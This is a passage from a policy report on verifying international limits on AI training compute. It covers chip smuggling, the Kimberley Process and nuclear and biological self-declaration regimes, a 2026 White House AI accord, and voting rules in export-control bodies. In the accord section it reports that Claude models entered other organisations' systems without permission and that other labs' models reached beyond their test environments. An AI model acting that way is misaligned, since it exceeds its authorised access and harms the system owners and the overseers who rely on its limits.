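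The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, which does not appear to have voted on it by early December. It could help against smugglers, since resellers and freight companies employ people who see the paperwork, and these companies often have assets that the United States can seize. It would do less against a government that hid its own data centre, because BIS could not collect a fine from that government and an informant might have no safe way to leave the country.

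### Old chips, domestic chips and scattered sites

Factory monitoring misses chips that left the factory before it began. If it worked perfectly from then on, the hidden stock could not grow, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement. That search would cover more than 20 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose starting with sales records, which domestic authorities would collect and international inspectors would spot-check. They expect that even secret government programmes bought most of their chips through traceable channels.

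Waiting for the hidden chips to become obsolete would not help much. A business replaces its H100s when newer chips make them uncompetitive, but someone evading the treaty only needs enough compute to reach its limit. A stock of 50,000 hidden H100s could complete another run of 10²⁶ FLOP every 59 days for as long as the chips still worked.

China's domestic production outside the scheme would keep adding to the gap, even if it were small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, those ratios put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. But 1% of what Nvidia was shipping at the end of 2025 would be nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 15 times the tolerable gap for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit on training would therefore need monitors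 in China's factories.

A cheat could also divide the chips among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and they recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. If a state put 1,000 H100s in each of ten ordinary buildings, each site would draw only about 1 MW, and a satellite would probably miss them all. Even if slow connections between the sites halved the chips' useful speed, the ten sites together would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 59 days.

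Spreading the chips across more sites also increases the cheat's risk of discovery, because every site needs staff, deliveries and a power supply. If each of ten sites had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would be found. Investigators could then follow that site's network connections to the rest.

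## Letting members certify themselves

A search for hidden chips is expensive and needs help from governments that may have something to hide. Under a lighter arrangement, each government would certify its own chip exports and each developer its own training runs, and everyone else would accept these statements unless they had reason to doubt them. The best evidence on how this works comes from the trade in rough (uncut) diamonds, where governments have relied on one another's certificates since 2003.

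### How the Kimberley Process works

During the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone financed their wars partly by selling diamonds. The campaign group Global Witness drew attention to the trade in 1998, and diamond companies began to fear a consumer boycott. South Africa called a meeting in Kimberley in 2000, which led to the Kimberley Process, a scheme that started in 2003. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union counts as a single member, according to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026).

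If a mining company in Botswana sells a parcel of diamonds to a dealer in Antwerp, Botswana's diamond office checks the company's records, seals the parcel in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate. The certificate states the stones' weight and value and names the exporter and importer. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), as published in British law, requires a certificate for every shipment and sets minimum standards for issuing it, but each government runs its own issuing office. When the parcel arrives, Belgian officials compare it with the certificate and confirm receipt to Botswana.

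The certificate covers the whole parcel and does not identify individual stones. It certifies that the exporter followed the scheme's rules, a narrower claim than most jewellery buyers would assume.

Participants can legally trade only with one another, according to the Kimberley Process website, so a country that loses its place also loses its legal market. Governments publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months, so analysts can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. Each participant also files an annual report.

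In 2003 the participants added peer review, which the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* describes. Teams from other governments, the industry and civil society visit a country and assess its controls. The host has to consent to the visit. The plenary, an annual meeting of all participants, then decides by consensus what to do about any failings.

### What the records revealed

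The scheme had an early success with the Republic of the Congo. Each of the country's certificates might have looked normal, but importing countries' figures showed that it was selling large quantities of diamonds, and a review team that visited in 2004 found far too little mining to produce them. Much of the supply had probably come from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. Participants removed the Republic of the Congo from the scheme that year and readmitted it in 2007.

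Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $26 million in 2001 to $142 million in 2005. Some of that increase came from stones that smugglers would previously have taken abroad. The civil war also ended in January 2002, which would have increased legal mining under any system, so the scheme was responsible for only part of the increase.

According to the Indian Express, the Kimberley Process itself claims far more, saying that its participants now prevent 99.8% of the trade in conflict diamonds. Nobody can count smuggled stones accurately enough to support such a precise figure, which also depends on the scheme's narrow definition of a conflict diamond.

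Matching records works less well when goods change hands many times. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). But ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) puts world mine production at less than 99 million carats. Some of the difference may come from old stocks or from stones that entered India more than once. Dealers sort and mix stones from several countries before selling them, and a certificate for a mixed parcel does not have to list where each stone came from.

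The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that American officials did not regularly inspect diamond shipments against their certificates, and that the United States lacked an effective way to confirm receipt to the exporting country. If a rich government with few diamond imports neglected these steps, a chip scheme should not assume that its members will take them just because the rules require it.

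Forged certificates are another weakness. The Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake documents purportedly from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 30 November 2026 the United Arab Emirates presented its first digital certificate, with a code that officials can scan to check who issued it and when. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026) reports that the paper version remains compulsory and that a trial with other countries will follow in 2027. The code makes forgery harder, but it doesn't stop the issuing office from certifying the wrong stones.

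### Marange and the Central African Republic

People began digging for diamonds in the Marange fields of eastern Zimbabwe in 2006, and the army took control of the area in late 2008. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people and then forced others, including children, to dig. A Kimberley Process review team visited in mid-2009, found serious violations of the scheme's rules and recommended suspending Zimbabwe.

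The participants could not agree to do so. In November 2009 they adopted a work plan under which a monitor had to approve exports from Marange. They then argued for two years about whether Zimbabwe was complying, and in November 2011 the plenary allowed certain mines there to resume exports.

Part of the difficulty was the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. At Marange, the government's own soldiers committed the violence. Zimbabwe's poor controls and the smuggling from the fields broke the scheme's rules, but the killings did not make the stones conflict diamonds, so an official could have certified them honestly.

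Global Witness, which had helped to start the scheme, left in December 2011 over the decision on Zimbabwe and the scheme's handling of Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. Another founding group, Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017 under its new name, IMPACT. Other civil society groups remained, but the scheme had lost two organisations that did their own investigations. Self-certification particularly needs people who will investigate a government without its permission.

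The rules applied more clearly to the Central African Republic, because rebels had taken over the country in March 2013. Participants suspended its exports two months later, but mining continued, and UN investigators estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country over the next year and a half. A dealer in a neighbouring country could then try to pass a smuggled stone off as local and obtain a genuine certificate for it.

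In 2015 the scheme began allowing exports from approved areas of the country, and in November 2024 it lifted the remaining restrictions. Suspension probably reduced what the rebels earned, since smugglers pay less than legal buyers, but it could not stop the trade. It also hurt diggers who had nothing to do with the rebels.

### A definition that has not changed

After Marange, campaigners and several governments wanted a definition that also covered abuses by state forces. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* gives the history of the attempts to change it. A three-year reform process ended without agreement in 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question more urgent, because Russia is a major diamond producer and its army is not a rebel movement.

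Agreement looked possible in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording for the definition. But that November's plenary in Dubai ended in deadlock after five days. Western countries wanted the definition to include armed forces controlled by a state, while many African producers said this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. ANI reports that the association's members account for about 60% of world production, so a new definition would have been of limited use if they rejected it.

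The next plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026 with the old definition still in force. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, asked participants to settle the matter that week. "We do not need another review and reform cycle," he told them. The meeting was due to close on 4 December.

The danger for AI is that members would accept honest certificates against an outdated standard. Diamonds have changed little since 2003, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a capable model needs, so a compute limit that took 23 years to revise would be useless long before it was revised.

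### Biological weapons: reports without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons and has 189 members but no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. Each government lists its highest-security laboratories and vaccine factories, any unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons programme. The reports are a political commitment, and a government that doesn't file one faces no penalty.

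In most years of the 2010s, only about 40% to 45% of members filed a report, and the share rose to slightly more than half in the early 2020s. *CBM statistics* (2024), a page run by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the countries that have filed, but the public can read a report only if the government that filed it consents.

Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, call the reports a promising tool that has suffered from low participation, doubts about their completeness and accuracy, and too little analysis. Because nobody has the job of comparing the reports with other evidence, a member might submit a suspicious one and never hear about it.

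The Soviet Union showed how little such a report can reveal. It was one of the three governments formally in charge of the treaty, and it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The reports it filed from 1987 did not disclose the programme, and senior scientists who defected did more to expose it. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 report, after those defections and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

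Members are still discussing whether to add verification. A working group can recommend new measures on transparency, compliance and verification, including legally binding ones, under a mandate quoted by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The group finished its seventh session in December 2025 without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and its chair scheduled another session for February 2026.

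The reports still have some value. If a government has already declared a high-security laboratory, its neighbours are less likely to mistake the building for a weapons plant. But this mainly helps honest governments reassure one another, and a government can learn little from a blank entry on a rival's form.

### What changed after Iraq

Nuclear safeguards also begin with a self-declaration. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on what a country had declared, and so they missed Iraq's secret programme. The agency could legally request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for an undeclared site and had little information about where to look.

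After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access in Iraq, and they uncovered the programme within months. The agency's board then confirmed that inspectors could use information from other governments and ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of their existing safeguards.

A country that adopts the protocol has to declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. Removing every particle from a building is hard, so a government trying to hide nuclear work may leave evidence without knowing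 it.

The protocol also uses foreign suppliers' records. A country that exports certain nuclear equipment must tell the agency what it sent, where and when. The agency can then ask the importing country to confirm the details. To hide a purchase of such equipment under this rule, Iraq would have needed its suppliers' governments to stay silent too.

More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains optional, so the countries that inspectors most want to visit can be the ones that refuse. Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in 2021. Still, after seeing what declarations alone could miss, the IAEA's members gave inspectors more rights instead of just asking governments for longer declarations.

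### When self-certification has held

These regimes suggest that a self-issued certificate is most reliable when someone else records the same transaction and has their own reason to record it accurately. A diamond importer, for example, has to account for its stones to its own tax authority. Biological laboratories conduct most of their research without an outside customer, so there may be no second record to compare with a government's report.

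There also needs to be a penalty for false statements. The Republic of the Congo lost its legal diamond market for three years. The Soviet Union faced no penalty for filing incomplete biological reports, and most countries that file no reports today aren't penalized either. The other members have to be willing to impose the penalty, which was doubtful in Zimbabwe's case.

Outsiders must also be able to inspect, because the first two conditions don't help with activity that nobody recorded. Kimberley teams need the host's consent. But an IAEA inspector under the Additional Protocol has an agreed right to enter, although a government can still break the agreement and refuse entry.

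The certifier's own interests matter too. When Sierra Leone's government certified diamonds, it was helping to cut off money from rebels who had tried to overthrow it, so it had good reason to do the job properly. Zimbabwe's government profited from the stones it was certifying, so the same paperwork was much less trustworthy there.

### Applying the conditions to chips

A chip export provides better evidence than a diamond export because it has two parties and every chip has a serial number. Suppose the United States certifies a shipment of 10,000 H100s to Malaysia, and the buyer registers 9,400. An official can list the serial numbers of the 600 missing chips and ask where each one went. A 6% difference in the weight of a diamond shipment might come from delays, mixed parcels or careless weighing, and the official would have no list of missing stones.

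Manufacturers also have records. TSMC knows roughly how many dies it made, and Nvidia knows how many finished chips it sold. To certify fewer exports than its companies had made, a government would need those companies to help hide the difference.

However, both parties to a sale may want to deceive the regulator. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the shell company did install its chips before sending them to China. The seller's and buyer's records would have matched and been accurate on the day of delivery, but they wouldn't have shown that the chips later moved. A scheme therefore also needs a record from someone who doesn't profit from the sale, such as the importing country's customs service, and later checks on where the chips are.

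That second official record often does not exist. Malaysia, for example, does not license imports of AI chips. If China certified the chips Huawei makes for Chinese data centres, no other government would have a sales record to compare with the certificate, so factory inspectors would have to provide the second record.

Penalties would also be easier to impose on some members than on others. The other members could refuse to sell chips to a small importing country that issued false certificates, much as Kimberley participants refused the Republic of the Congo's diamonds. They could hardly exclude the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, without losing their own supply. The same is true of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and which already has an unusual position in the Kimberley Process. The threat of losing supplies is therefore more credible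 against importers that certify themselves than against exporters that do.

For exports, self-certification seems workable if the importing government registers serial numbers and outsiders can check a random sample of the chips. The technical checks already described would make those inspections cheaper. The exporting government usually wants to stop diversion anyway, so its interests are closer to Sierra Leone's than to Zimbabwe's.

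### Where the diamond comparison fails

Chips are easier to certify than diamonds. More than a million people dig for diamonds by hand, often without a licence, so many stones have no reliable first record, whereas a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Dealers can also obscure where diamonds came from by combining parcels from different mines, but mixing chips together doesn't erase their individual histories.

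Diamonds are also far easier to carry than AI chips. At about $104 a carat, the average value of India's imports in 2025, a kilogram of rough diamonds is worth around $520,000. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs roughly 1.2 kg and costs $10,000 to $40,000, so diamonds are worth between 15 and 60 times as much per kilogram. Customs officers are more likely to notice a pallet of servers than diamonds in a coat pocket.

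A chip scheme is also harder than the Kimberley Process, which covers a diamond only until someone cuts and polishes it. A chip can be used to cause harm for years after its last legitimate sale, so an export certificate covers only the beginning of the period when harm is possible.

Consumers also put pressure on the diamond trade that they are unlikely to put on chipmakers. People buy diamonds as symbols and may not want one with a violent history, which gives jewellers a reason to support certification. Someone who uses a chatbot can't easily tell which chips it runs on, let alone whether they were smuggled.

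A small leak also matters more for AI chips than for diamonds. If the Kimberley Process does stop 99.8% of conflict diamonds, the remaining 0.2% can finance only a small war. The same share of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents, five times the number that could go unaccounted for over a year under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike diamonds, chips also become more useful when they are brought together.

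The most important difference may be who is likely to cheat. Governments in the Kimberley Process are supposed to act against rebels, whereas under a treaty that limited training they would certify themselves, and the suspected violator might be the same ministry that signed the certificate. The closest diamond equivalent is Marange, where the scheme did worst.

### Applying the conditions to training runs

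When a company trains a model on its own chips in its own building, there may be no buyer or seller involved, and its declaration may be the only record of how much compute it used. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators, owns data centres and trains its own models. For such a company, outsiders' records can only put an upper limit on the total. A chip manufacturer may know how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company knows how much power the site used.

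A developer that rents its chips does have a counterparty. Suppose a customer hires all 10,000 H100s in the imagined data centre for 90 days. The owner's invoice would show 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the customer declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, the regulator could ask it to explain why its utilisation was under 12%. The explanation might be innocent, such as a run that kept crashing or heavy inference on the same chips.

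This works only if the cloud company reports to the regulator directly. If the developer submits the invoices, it can leave some out. It could also rent from several companies, perhaps under different names, so that no single invoice looks large. The regulator would need to know which customers belong to the same parent company and add up their chip-hours.

Cloud companies are not always neutral, either. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These companies keep careful records because they want to be paid, and falsifying an invoice would risk trouble with auditors and tax authorities. But a cloud company that owns part of its customer has less reason to report suspicions voluntarily.

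The EU's rules already meet two of the conditions fairly well, because the AI Office can fine providers and examine their documents and models. Requiring cloud companies to report large training runs would supply much of the missing second record. For a run inside a military data centre, all three conditions could fail, since the government would own the chips, decide on any penalty and control who entered the building.

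### The White House accord

Six companies are now testing a voluntary version of self-certification. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord creates no new legal duties, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

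It sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
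4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord's wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contains no request for training-compute totals or records of chip holdings, even though Nvidia signed it. It is relevant to compute declarations as a test of whether developers can credibly vouch for themselves with an auditor's help.

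The auditor is the strongest part of the accord, because developers otherwise do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can choose its own. BIS also lets exporters choose the laboratories that test H200s for China, but it can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The accord gives nobody the power to disqualify an auditor who is too lenient.

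In early December, the companies and the government agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by that date to review compliance.

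This order is odd because the auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to apply, and the boards may be reviewing compliance with rules that are only days old. The companies also have to monitor their models in "critical areas", but nobody had fully defined these by the December meeting, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by the US outlet Semafor. The Kimberley participants, by contrast, agreed on a definition before they issued their first certificate.

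Some AI companies have disclosed their own failures, which gives some idea of what self-certification could catch. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the intended environment. But a break-in has a victim who may notice it and complain, which gives the company a reason to report it first. A company that understates its training total lacks that reason, because the understatement has no such victim.

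State law may provide some of what the accord lacks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the promise to hire auditors with new California laws that create a process to validate AI auditors, and notes that Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent evaluation. The law firm warns that the companies' plan to meet regularly and agree on standards could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

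A company that lied publicly about an audit might also face action under existing consumer protection or securities law, but only if someone outside the company found out. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show them to the government or the public.

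## Setting voting rules and admitting members

A government that issues false certificates keeps its place in a scheme until the other members agree to act against it. Many existing regimes decide such matters by consensus, meaning a proposal passes unless at least one member objects.

A chip scheme would need rules for updating its standard, admitting members and finding a member in breach. If these decisions require consensus, disagreement leaves the old standard in force, the applicant out and the accused member in good standing.

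Consensus also gets harder as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. A group of ten would pass it about 82% of the time, and a group of 42 only about 43%. The true figures would differ because governments bargain and follow their allies, but every new member is another possible objector.

### Updating the standard

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and has coordinated export controls since 1996 on conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Members agree on lists of goods, and each then controls exports under its own law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts it among four such regimes, all of which operate by consensus.

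The Wassenaar process was slow even when members got on. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that members hold one plenary meeting a year and that adding a technology to the list can take up to three years. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 23-fold over three years, so a new limit on training compute would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

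Russia has vetoed major additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so other members have adopted the blocked controls themselves. France imposed national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, followed by the United Kingdom in March and Canada in June. That September, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced similar controls, with a licence exception for countries whose own controls are equivalent. Eleven countries qualified at first (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though some qualified for only some of the 24 technologies. This smaller group has no secretariat and holds no votes.

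In September 2025, the European Union updated its control list to include items that EU governments supported but the multilateral export control regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that these items include advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing semiconductors.

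One drawback of parallel controls is that national lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* points out. Before the EU update, a company could also move goods freely from a member state that controlled them to one that might not, and export them from there. In a chip scheme, the same accelerator might need a certificate in one country but not in another.

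The Wassenaar Arrangement still partly works. In December 2025 its chair reported updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Members seem able to reach consensus on changes when none of them has much to lose, but a definition of a controlled AI chip would put more at stake for some of them. The blocked proposals were still useful, because members had discussed the controls at Wassenaar before they adopted them at home.

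That workaround suits export controls because the governments that want them include most of the important suppliers. It would not work for a limit on training. If China or the United States blocked a lower limit, the others could adopt it among themselves, but it would not bind the country that objected, which would be one of the two whose training runs they most wanted to restrain.

### Admitting a member

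The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets common rules for nuclear exports. Seven supplier countries created it in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. It now has 48 members. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, they must reach consensus before inviting another.

In 2001 the members agreed on factors to consider when judging an applicant. One is compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but this is not a requirement. India has never signed the NPT and could not join it without giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

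The United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology. In September 2008, under American pressure, the NSG exempted India from the rule that bars such sales to countries without IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Suppliers could then sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists what India had promised, including separating its civilian facilities from the rest, signing an Additional Protocol and aligning its export controls with the NSG's.

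India and Pakistan, neither of which has signed the NPT, both applied for full membership in 2016. China led the opposition at that June's plenary in Seoul. Its negotiator, Wang Qun, called NPT membership "a pillar, not something that China set", according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*. New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria also opposed admitting India, diplomats told Reuters (*China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*).

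Rivalry complicated the debate over the principle for admitting members to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, reports that China encouraged Pakistan to apply and made clear that it would not approve India without opening the way for Pakistan. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman, drafted criteria that could apply to every applicant. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the draft favoured India. The NSG has made no membership decision since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia are now also waiting to join.

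India is still waiting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its government told parliament in July 2025 that no member explicitly opposed its application but that some had raised procedural objections over the NPT (Department of Atomic Energy, *India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). In June 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi was still collecting endorsements, including one from Slovakia, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The NSG chair's report to an NPT conference in May 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), covered changes to the control lists and did not mention India's application.

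Hibbs considers it very unlikely that India will lose its waiver, because revoking it would take another consensus. The consensus rule that keeps India from becoming a member therefore also protects its exemption. If a chip scheme exempted an important outsider by consensus, the exemption would probably be permanent unless the text included an expiry date.

The 2001 factors also left members much room to object. A chip scheme could leave less by admitting any applicant that passed a published test, such as having a working chip registry and accepting random inspections. Members would then argue about whether the applicant had passed, which is a narrower question than whether they want to admit it.

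Admitting rivals is also difficult, because whichever joins first can veto the other. NSG members could agree that a new member may not vote on its rival's admission, but Hibbs objects that this would compromise the consensus rule on a very important decision.

China has also met resistance as an applicant. It joined the NSG in the 2000s, but existing members had concerns about its proliferation record, and its applications to the other three regimes stalled. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) quotes a diplomatic source who expects "different views" among members if China pursues Wassenaar now. Small countries' applications can stall too. In a document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the Montenegrin government accuses Russia of obstructing new members that meet all the conditions.

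### Finding a member in breach

If a finding requires consensus that includes the accused government, that government can veto it. CSIS notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, so removing Russia would require the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Even if the accused government has no veto, an ally may object on its behalf.

The IAEA's board can decide nuclear safeguards cases by majority vote. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either could have blocked the finding under a consensus rule.

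### Taiwan

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a scheme that certifies governments needs some arrangement with the authorities there. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes its membership of organisations for states.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided the question of statehood by letting a "separate customs territory" join if it fully controls its own trade policy. Taiwan became a member on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. It has the same rights as other members, including the right to bring disputes. It helped that China also wanted to join and that governments had understood since 1992 that China would go first, which it did by three weeks.

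The Kimberley Process gives Taiwan much less. It recognises a "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" that has met the scheme's minimum requirements, so participants can trade with it, but Taiwan is not a participant and has no say in decisions. Its presence at meetings also depends on China tolerating it. In May 2017, Chinese delegates disrupted the opening of a meeting in Perth to protest against a Taiwanese delegation, which then had to leave.

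Taiwan can also follow rules without being a member. CSIS lists it among the non-members that have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's. The IAEA is a more useful precedent for a chip scheme, because its inspectors still enter and check Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan lost its membership in the early 1970s. The agency describes the relationship as non-governmental.

If China helped to found a chip scheme that admitted members by consensus and let them buy only from certified members, it could keep Taiwan out. The other members would then have to stop buying from TSMC, which is hardly imaginable, or exempt the largest source of the chips they were trying to count. China would lose relatively little, because US controls already stop most Chinese firms from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC. It could use its veto to demand concessions on other issues, or insist on certifying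 Taiwanese factories itself, which Taiwan would surely refuse.

The founders could avoid this by settling Taiwan's status in the original text, before anyone has a veto over admissions. They could open membership to customs territories, as the WTO does, or certify TSMC's factories as sites and have the inspecting agency sign an agreement with the authorities in Taiwan. Site certification seems easier for Beijing to accept, since it doesn't require taking a position on who governs Taiwan. But Taiwan would then have to apply rules it had no vote on, and might reasonably ask for more in return for letting inspectors into its most valuable industry.

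### Majorities and automatic updates

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. In April 2021 the members used this procedure to suspend Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia voted against the suspension but could not block it.

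The convention also limits who votes on inspections. When one member requests a short-notice inspection of another, the 41-member executive council has 12 hours to block it, which requires a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the requesting member nor the member to be inspected may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead unless 31 governments vote against it, though this rule has not yet been tested.

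Excluding only the accused member from the vote is a weaker remedy, because an ally can still block the decision. In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted "consensus minus one" for gross violations of its commitments, and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia, which had no ally willing to object. The rule would have been little use against Russia after 2022, because Belarus could have objected.

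For a body of 42 members, all of them voting, the number of governments needed to stop a decision varies enormously:

| Rule | Objections needed to stop a decision |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 |
| Consensus minus one | 1, other than the accused |
| Two-thirds majority | 15 |
| Inspection proceeds unless three-quarters object | 32 |
| Ruling stands unless everyone rejects it | 42 |

The last rule comes from the WTO, where a panel's ruling on a dispute stands unless every member rejects it, including the winner. This rule removed the loser's veto, but appointments to the WTO's appeals body still needed consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear cases. A government that loses can now keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Designers of a chip scheme would have to check whether any member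 could veto appointing inspectors or approving the budget, as well as the main votes.

Members can update technical standards without a new agreement each time. Under the main treaty on ship safety, a technical amendment takes effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments that don't respond count as accepting, so a member that wants to keep the old standard has to persuade others to object.

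A compute limit could work the same way, with a cut every year unless enough members objected. The size of the cut would be contentious. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies dividing the limit by about 2.8 each year, but their confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3. An independent panel could measure progress and propose a figure, and members would then vote on whether to reject it.

China would be unlikely to accept weighting those objections by computing capacity, as the shipping treaty does by tonnage. The United States has well over half of the world's AI computing capacity and could block any update alone, but China, with about a tenth, could not. The drawback of one vote per country is that governments with almost no AI chips could outvote the two that own most of them.

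### A founding club

A small group can also begin without the likely objectors and put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it initially. It came into force only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to make sacrifices while most of the market carried on unchanged.

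From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members. A ban on exports to non-members followed in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. The only exception was for a non-member that the members found to be obeying the protocol's limits and that supplied data to prove it. In effect, members could certify a country's conduct without admitting it. Taiwan, which could not join, wrote the phase-out into its own law.

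By 2009 every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its bans on trade with non-members probably helped, especially with countries that exported refrigerators and electronics, but manufacturers were also developing affordable substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. It is therefore impossible to say how far the bans would have worked without the money.

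The protocol also removed the veto on updates. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, provided that majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting agree. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still requires each country to ratify an amendment.

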